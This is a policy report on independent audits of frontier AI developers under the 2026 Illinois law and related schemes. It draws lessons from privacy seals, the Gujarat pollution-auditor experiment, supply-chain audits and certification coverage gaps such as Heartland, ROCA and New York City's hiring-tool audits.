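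According to Mascellino, the accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as done.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois had already made outside audits compulsory by then. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had regulated large AI developers earlier but without requiring audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that AI companies backed the bill. They may have expected it to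 add little cost, since California's law already required the largest of them to publish safety frameworks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a model that large but revenue below the threshold must report serious incidents and publish some facts about its models, but it does not need an audit.

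A large developer must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that its model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework has to explain how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and protects its unreleased models from theft.

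Once a year, the developer must hire an outsider to audit whether it has complied with these duties, including its duty to follow its own framework. The law sets several conditions for the auditor:

- It must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other.
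- The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result.
- The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The last condition will be the hardest to apply. American accountants have generally accepted auditing standards for company accounts, but nobody has written an equivalent for the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could use its profession's rules on evidence and independence to help establish whether staff had followed the framework, but it could not use them to judge whether a test for biological-weapons knowledge was any good.

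No state body approves the auditors. The developer decides which firm is competent, and the attorney general could presumably challenge a bad choice in court, but only after the audit. California's planned system, by contrast, would require the state to check some auditors in advance.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses the internal controls, and explains its methods and how it handles conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to test a model. The developer sets its own thresholds for danger, as a company sets its own limits under ISO/IEC 42001.

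Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but generally has to describe what it removed and why. If the officials ask to see more, the developer may apparently redact that version too. But another clause exempts unredacted reports in the officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some.

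A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Britain could fine a company of that size about $20 million for selling a camera with a default password. The published report may worry a developer more than the fine, because customers, investors and opposing lawyers can read it. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns clients that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits.

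A developer may be able to follow federal rules instead if Illinois officials designate rules that are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it has no incident reporting and requires nothing. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, thinks the audit duty may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws.

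### When the Illinois duties start

Law firms have given clients different dates for when the law takes effect. Cooley gives 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027, with some duties following a year later, and Wilson Sonsini describes the same two stages.

The enacted text supports Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini. Section 99 puts the Act into effect on 1 January 2027, but Section 10 delays two duties, publishing a framework and hiring an auditor, until 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire its auditor. Cooley's date is correct for the audits but not for the Act as a whole. A developer that relied on it could fail to file a year of incident reports, which are due within 72 hours, and could owe $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure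 statement.

From January 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they conducted under their frameworks whenever they release a new model, but it doesn't require them to have a framework until 2028. Developers with frameworks under California's law can use those in the meantime.

### Audits before auditors

The dates in Illinois, California and the accord fall in an awkward order:

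| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The accord's signatories have hired external auditors |
| 1 January 2027 | The Illinois Act takes effect, without the audits |
| 31 January 2027 | The signatories have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit duty begins; California's rules for designating verification organisations are due |
| 1 January 2029 | California's registry of AI auditors must exist |
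| No date | An accredited scheme for auditing frontier developers |

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors a year before California's registry has to exist. The closest accredited service is ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which wasn't written for catastrophic risks. So the first auditors will have to design their own methods, and their clients will have to judge whether those methods are adequate.

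The shortage may be less severe than this suggests. Probably only ten or so companies will meet both of Illinois's thresholds in 2028, and a handful of good teams could audit them all. The larger problem is that nobody will be able to tell the good teams from the others.

### Demand first or methods first

Supporters of early legal demand can point out that nobody invests much in a service without customers. A firm that wants to audit frontier developers has to hire people those developers would pay very well, which is hard to do on the chance that a law will pass. Auditors also need access to develop their methods, and Illinois gives them a right to internal documents that outsiders otherwise see only when a developer chooses to show them. AI is also changing faster than standards committees work, so a legislature that waited for settled methods might wait indefinitely.

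The opposing worry is that early audits will lock in a low standard. If firms spend three years selling reviews of paperwork, they and their clients will have reasons to resist stricter audits. Readers may also take a clean report as proof that a model is safe. Written criteria preceded penalties under both PCI DSS and the British device law. About three years passed between the joint card standard and Visa's deadline, and nearly four between EN 303 645 and the British law. The AI Act's dates were set before its criteria were written, and they had to be moved.

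The examples suggest that a law can safely require a company to hire an auditor, open its records, publish the report and disclose incidents before there is an agreed way to measure a model's danger. But it shouldn't make permission to release a model depend on a test result until different laboratories get the same result. Illinois mostly follows this rule, because it punishes developers for having no audit or for ignoring their own framework, and never for a model's score.

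The Illinois Act's weakness is that it does not require audits to improve from one year to the next. Auditors must describe their methods, so officials could compare the reports, identify the most informative methods and ask the legislature to require them. The emergency management agency's first annual report, which can recommend changes to the Act, is due by 1 January 2029. But the agency may have few audits to compare by then because the Act, like the accord, sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

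## Keeping paid assessors honest

Laws and accords that require AI developers to hire outside auditors generally let the developers choose and pay the auditors. An auditor who reports bad news can therefore lose next year's fee. Privacy seals for websites had the same problem in the 1990s, and economists later tested a remedy on polluting factories in India.

### TRUSTe and the websites that paid it

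The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, founded TRUSTe as a non-profit in 1997. Member websites could display its privacy seal. TRUSTe's corporate backers hoped private certification would keep the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from regulating online privacy. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

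*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) recounts that TRUSTe at first required members only to have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. Some rules that TRUSTe added later repeated what websites already had to do, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. Members paid up to $7,999 a year. TRUSTe's (2007) fact sheet listed 2,490 participating sites and $4.4 million in seal revenue, or about $1,800 per site. No shareholder profited from lenient decisions, but TRUSTe still lost income whenever it expelled a member.

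In 2006 TRUSTe received 3,257 complaints and expelled one company. About half the complaints concerned passwords or bills or made no sense, and only 13 accused a site of violating its privacy policy, so the ratio is less bad than it looks. But TRUSTe also missed serious problems. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own policy. TRUSTe had expelled Gratis before the attorney general sued.

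TRUSTe transferred its assets to a new for-profit company in July 2008. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) describes TRUSTe as the largest privacy trustmark at the time, with over 2,000 members.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over claims that it had deceived consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every member each year. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleges that TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also kept recertifying members whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. It said the skipped reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than 5% of its seal revenue for 2006. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

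TRUSTe began skipping reviews two years before it became a for-profit company, so the change of status can't explain all of the skipped reviews. It collected the renewal fee whether or not anyone did the review, and members had no reason to complain when a review was skipped.

### Why untrustworthy sites wanted the seal

Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, compared sites certified by TRUSTe with uncertified ones among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. He identified the certified sites from TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated service whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed sites' downloads on virtual computers and looked for spyware.

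| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site a little less.

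Economists call it *adverse selection* when the people or companies with the most to hide are the keenest to join. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains more, and if the certifier barely checks, the site pays no more for the seal than the honest shop does. Such a scheme can survive for years if some visitors learn slowly, or never learn, what the seal is worth. TRUSTe's early members were mostly reputable companies, and their reputation helped to sell the seal to later ones. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, but the untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% by January 2000 and 3.4% by January 2006. These figures rest on the assumption that each site behaved in the past as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

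TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. One of Edelman's four named examples had never been certified and was on the membership list by mistake.

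The mistake matters little to the main result, because about 27 of the 50 bad ratings would have to be wrong to bring TRUSTe's members down to the rate for other sites. The result also doesn't depend on TRUSTe's members having more complicated websites, since it held when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The objection about privacy is stronger, because SiteAdvisor could fail a site that had kept every promise behind the seal. TRUSTe allowed members to send hundreds of emails a week if their policies disclosed this. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour.

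BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Edelman concludes that its seal had some positive value, but the evidence is weak. If its members had been no better than other sites, chance would still have produced three or fewer bad ratings about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or forms, he estimated that members were worse than other sites, though chance could explain that too. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

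### Privacy certification under EU law

The European Union gave privacy seals a legal framework in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 42 sets up voluntary certification of how organisations handle personal data. The criteria must be approved by a national data protection authority or by the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. Certificates last at most three years. Applicants must give the certifier the information and access it needs.

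Under Article 43, a data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both must accredit certifiers to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, and to extra requirements that the authority sets. A certifier must show that it is independent and has no conflicts of interest. The authority can order it to withdraw a certificate and can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. TRUSTe faced nothing comparable, because the FTC could act against it only for deceiving the public. But the regulation still lets applicants choose and pay their certifiers.

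The Board approved the first seal valid across the EU, Europrivacy, in October 2022, almost four and a half years after the regulation began to apply and six and a half after its adoption. A German data protection authority had already led an EU-funded seal, EuroPriSe, from 2007.

Few organisations seem to have used Europrivacy. The Board's public register lists approved schemes rather than certified companies, so there is no official total, but a reasonable guess is dozens or perhaps a few hundred, far below TRUSTe's membership in 2008. A certificate does not reduce a company's legal responsibility. An authority must take it into account when setting a fine, but for many companies that is a small benefit for a demanding assessment.

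Voluntary schemes therefore tend to be either strict and small, like BBBOnLine's, or lax and large, like TRUSTe's. Compulsory assessment removes the adverse selection because all companies have to take part, but bad companies can still look for lenient assessors.

### DigiNotar and the PIP breast implants

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its regular audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers. After the break-in, investigators found unpatched software, a weak administrator password and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined. The audits had looked at how DigiNotar managed security but evidently did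 not test whether an attacker could get in. DigiNotar discovered the break-in weeks before the public learned of it, and went bankrupt that September.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel for most of the 2000s. At least 300,000 women received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and inspected it regularly, but announced its visits in advance. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. The certifier also did not test implants from the production line or compare how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

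In both cases, the assessor relied on what the company showed it, and a stricter rule on payment would not have corrected that. Neither case shows that the assessor softened its report to please a client.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the more polluting factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme already had several familiar safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

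Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years:

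- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

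The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning their auditors that this might happen.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of the sampled plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

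Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The same firms reported more honestly when a plant could no longer replace them and somebody might repeat their measurements, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of it, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the behavior of the regulator, which warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but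 in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where a bad report was likely to lead to one of these actions.

The experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the rules depend on one another. For example, auditors could pocket the higher pay if nobody checked their work, and even with checks, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. Two years may have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

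The regulator approved similar reforms in 2012 but put them into effect only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that now assigns auditors across the state, so neither plants nor officials choose them. Plants pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price.

### What makes auditors report more violations

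Companies that sell clothes, toys and electronics hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 such audits by one large audit firm in 66 countries. The average audit found 6.5 violations. The paper compares audits of the same supplier at different times, which removes the effect of permanent differences between suppliers.

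| Condition of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes somebody who audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course in auditing skills | 2% more |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

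More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Teams reported slightly more violations on surprise visits, but the difference could be due to chance.

The study was observational, so suppliers that paid for an audit may have differed at the time in some way the researchers did not measure. Unlike in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated the audits, nobody repeated these, so the reports that listed more violations may not have been more accurate.

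Who pays the auditor has a modest effect compared with the 80% drop in false reports in Gujarat. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap has a plausible explanation. Even when the supplier paid, a buyer had usually decided that the factory needed an audit and wanted to know the result. In Gujarat, the plant chose its own auditor, and the regulator that received the reports rarely read them closely. If this explains the gap, the source of the money matters less than who can dismiss the auditor and whether anybody checks the work.

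### How AI developers control their evaluators

AI developers can influence how an assessment is done as well as who does it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it noted that it had relatively little time and used only simple software around the model. A developer can also give an evaluator a version of the model without the tools that customers will have, or invite the evaluator in only days before release.

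Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on plants for fees. METR, a non-profit, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see an unreleased model. If an evaluator publishes an embarrassing result, the developer could invite a different one next time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors deeper access, including to model internals, training processes and staff. It has contributors from AIUC, UL Solutions and several non-profit evaluators, which would gain work from more auditing. It sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, they use more non-public information and examine the whole organisation. At level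 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Better access would help with problems like those at PIP and DigiNotar, where the assessor did not see what mattered. It would have helped less in Gujarat, where auditors could already sample the chimneys and drains and many apparently chose not to.

### Judging the proposed safeguards

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to keep auditors independent. The table compares these rules and one from California with the evidence from Gujarat and the supplier audits.

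| Safeguard | Closest evidence | How much to expect from it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose financial ties | Everybody in Gujarat knew that plants paid, and reports were still false | Little by itself |
| Standard contract terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor | Random assignment was part of the package that worked | A lot if the developer loses the choice, less if it keeps it |
| Waiting periods before staff move between developers and auditors | No direct test; returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations | Probably a small gain |
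| Payment that doesn't come directly from the developer | Part of the Gujarat package; 8% fewer violations when suppliers paid | Useful, mainly with other rules |
| An "auditor of auditors" and independent checks on audit quality | Repeat readings were part of the package | A lot if it repeats tests, less if it only reads files |
| No payment that depends on the result (California) | Never tested separately | Necessary but easy to get round |

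California's SB 813 lets an independent verification organization charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but bars payment that depends on the result, according to GovBuddy's copy of the law. The ban prevents a company from offering a bonus for a pass. The company can still hire a more lenient assessor next time, so assessors can still expect to earn more over several years by being lenient.

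"Market rates" are also weaker protection than they sound. In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to pay for the measurements. If most developers want a quick, favourable report, the market rate for an AI audit will be the price of that kind of report. California's agency could set a minimum number of hours or tests for each type of audit, or publish a fixed fee based on the cost of a thorough audit.

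AI auditors may have a stronger incentive to file false reports than Gujarat's auditors because they will have so few clients. Suppose an auditor loses one client when it honestly reports bad results, but loses all its clients if it is caught filing a false report. If every client pays the same, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of detection is greater than one divided by the number of clients. That threshold is about 7% for an auditor with 15 clients and 50% for an auditor with two. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, the developer can't punish an honest report by hiring another firm, so a much smaller risk of detection is enough to keep the auditor honest.

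Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI developers than for textile plants. Only about ten developers may fall under the Illinois audit duty, and an auditor has to learn each one's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. A state agency could assign each developer an audit firm for three years, let the developer object to a specific conflict of interest, and require the firm to rotate the people on its team. The developers could pay fixed fees into a pool.

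Repeat checks could start sooner, because they don't require a new way of hiring auditors. A second evaluator could repeat a random 20% of the tests on the same frozen model version. If an auditor had softened five results, the sample would have a 67% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). One disagreement would prove little, since a model's answers vary from run to run, so an AI scheme would have to judge auditors on many tests. The researchers in Gujarat similarly averaged the differences across nine measures of air and water pollution before setting an auditor's bonus.

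*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes letting auditors define their own metrics and adjust their methods as problems emerge, which may conflict with repeat checks. The colleges could check Gujarat's auditors because both measured the same pollutants at the same places in the same way. If each AI auditor invents its own tests, a second evaluator cannot easily tell leniency from a difference in method. A scheme could divide the audit into a fixed set of tests that a second evaluator can repeat and an open investigation in which the auditor follows its own judgement and keeps full logs. The second evaluator should access the model through an ordinary customer's account whenever possible, so that the developer doesn't know which requests belong to a check.

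## Stating what the certificate does not cover

Even an honest and competent assessor can issue a misleading certificate, because customers tend to assume that it covers whatever worries them. A coverage gap is a risk that customers think the certificate covers but that its scope or tests leave out. Schemes create these gaps when they include the wrong systems in the scope, test a configuration that customers don't use, leave an important property untested, or exempt some of the parties who cause the harm.

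### The wrong boundary: Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for more than 250,000 American businesses. In late 2007, intruders entered its corporate network by typing database commands into a poorly written web form, an attack known as SQL injection. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) recounts a workshop at which the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, explained that the intruders then spent almost six months getting into the separate network that processed payments. There they installed software that copied card numbers as they passed through.

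Assessors found Heartland compliant with PCI DSS, the card companies' security standard, several times while the flaw was there. One of those findings came in April 2008, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009). By Cheney's dates, the intruders were probably already in the corporate network. Carr concluded that audits need a wide enough scope to catch an attacker who starts outside the payment systems.

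The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. About two months later, intruders got in with a refrigeration contractor's login and later stole the details of 40 million cards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies on press reports and outside experts, shows how the standard's scope mattered. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks. But the contractor apparently used a billing system that was not technically part of the payment network, and Target rarely asked small contractors for a second proof.

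In practice the two were connected. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported from a confidential document that Verizon's security experts tested Target's network days after the breach and found nothing to stop an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. A wider assessment would not have solved everything, since Target's staff also seem to have ignored repeated warnings from their security software.

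After the Heartland breach, the council that maintains PCI DSS replied that a company can pass an assessment and fall out of compliance later. Its general manager, Bob Russo, called the criticism unfair because "we don't even know if they were compliant" (Hines, 2009, *PCI Chiefs Defend Standard(s), Plans*). According to Computerworld, a Visa executive said that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. Visa had just removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and restored it that May.

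The flaw at Heartland was years older than the breach, so although companies do change their systems after an assessment, that can't explain this case. Either the assessors missed the flaw or the web form was wrongly left out of scope. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that if certified companies are repeatedly found noncompliant after a breach, the certification process has broken down. The council's reply is also very hard to disprove, since an investigator who looks for a broken rule after a break-in will usually find one.

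Russo's better point was that nobody knows how many more breaches there would have been without the standard. Yvette Clarke, who chaired a congressional hearing on the subject, agreed that the standard was not worthless. But she wanted to dispel the "myth" that compliance is enough to keep a company secure, according to CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009).

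### An unrealistic configuration: Windows NT

Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating under the Orange Book in 1995, but Schneier recalled that the rating was for a machine with no network connection and no removable disks. The evaluators had reason to leave the network out, because the Orange Book was written for single computers. But Microsoft sold Windows NT largely for use on networks, and a customer who connected the machine to one no longer had the rated configuration.

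The rating was still useful, because controls that kept one user out of another's files on an isolated machine would probably also work on a connected one. But the evaluators could not show whether someone could break in remotely, which became many customers' main worry during those years. Microsoft had no C2 rating that included a networked configuration until late 1999, when Windows NT 4.0 earned one. Windows 2000 went on sale a few months later.

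### An untested property: the ROCA flaw

RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues disclosed in *ROCA* that software on chips made by Infineon chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made them much easier to find. An attacker needed only the public key, without physical access to the chip. The computing time to break a key cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit one.

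Chips with the flaw had held certificates since at least 2012, both under the Common Criteria at a high assurance level, EAL5+, and under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Laboratories attack such chips with lasers and probes, but those tests, however good, did not help here because the attack ran on ordinary computers. The researchers found the flaw by statistically analyzing a large number of keys they had generated on smart cards. A laboratory could have done the same if its test plan had called for it.

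Germany's certification authority, which certified many Infineon chips, routinely wrote in its reports that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. A careful reader could therefore have known about this gap, but not that the keys were weak. Most people had little chance of reading the report, because other manufacturers built the chips into their own products and a customer might not have known that a device contained one. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there could be hundreds of times more.

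### An exempted party: New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students examined 391 employers as job seekers would and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants.

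Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Two employers can therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one needs an audit. The students could not tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law, had no such tool, or had decided the law didn't cover theirs. Some may have given up their tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found.

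Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows bias could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much larger discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, published by employers, software vendors and auditors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

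The calculation has two weaknesses that a reader could easily miss:

- Applicants who don't state their race or sex can drop out of it. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. If another 40 applicants left the question blank, and they were all women of whom eight advanced, the true ratio is 0.71.
- For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% needs to know who scores in the top 5%, where the differences may be much larger.

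The audits also don't have to cover age or disability. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave unclear whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer could pass with a fair scoring tool even if its recruiters then ignored older women's scores.

Weak enforcement widened the exemption in practice. New York City's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, operators misrouted 75% of them.

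### Reading a scope statement

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, named four services, which were Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock lets customers build applications on models from several developers. A bank using Bedrock to build a customer-service chatbot might hear from a salesperson that the platform is "ISO 42001 certified".

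| What the bank should look for | What the scope covers | What the bank could wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work the auditor examined | AWS's | The developer of the model inside the chatbot is certified too |
| Which products | Four named services | Every AI service that AWS sells is included |
| Which configuration | The services as AWS runs them | The bank's own instructions, data and tools are included |
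| Which property | How AWS manages AI risks | The chatbot's answers are accurate and harmless |

AWS openly named the services, but that list is lost when somebody reduces the certificate to a logo on a slide. The bank also has to work out the exclusions itself, because a scope statement normally lists what is included. The first page of a better certificate would list the wrong assumptions readers are most likely to make, in words a purchasing officer understands.

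The name of the assessment can also mislead. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that these words risk losing their meaning unless people better understand the specific goals behind them. The bank learns almost nothing from "audited for safety", but it can work out what to check next if the description is "tested for whether it reveals one customer's account details to another".

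### Where AI laws and audits leave gaps

The Illinois Act requires audits only of developers above its revenue and computing thresholds. This spares small companies a large expense and limits demand for the few auditors available. But the danger of a model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, and computing power is an imperfect measure of ability. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model trained two years from now without exceeding the threshold could match one trained today with four times that amount.

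A scheme that tests models just before release also misses models that are still in internal use. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. An internal model can still write insecure code, or attack other systems if its developer loses control of it. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside the leading companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Those evaluators could see internal models early if their terms of access covered such models.

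Even a well-tested model is only one part of the system people use. A hospital might connect it to patient records, tell it to be brief and let it book appointments, none of which the model's developer tested. A certificate for the model alone would not cover these additions, just as the C2 rating for Windows NT without a network did not cover networked computers. A certificate for the whole system should list the model version, instructions, tools and data sources, along with the changes that would take the system out of scope. Otherwise the hospital could add a tool for changing prescriptions and keep displaying the same certificate.

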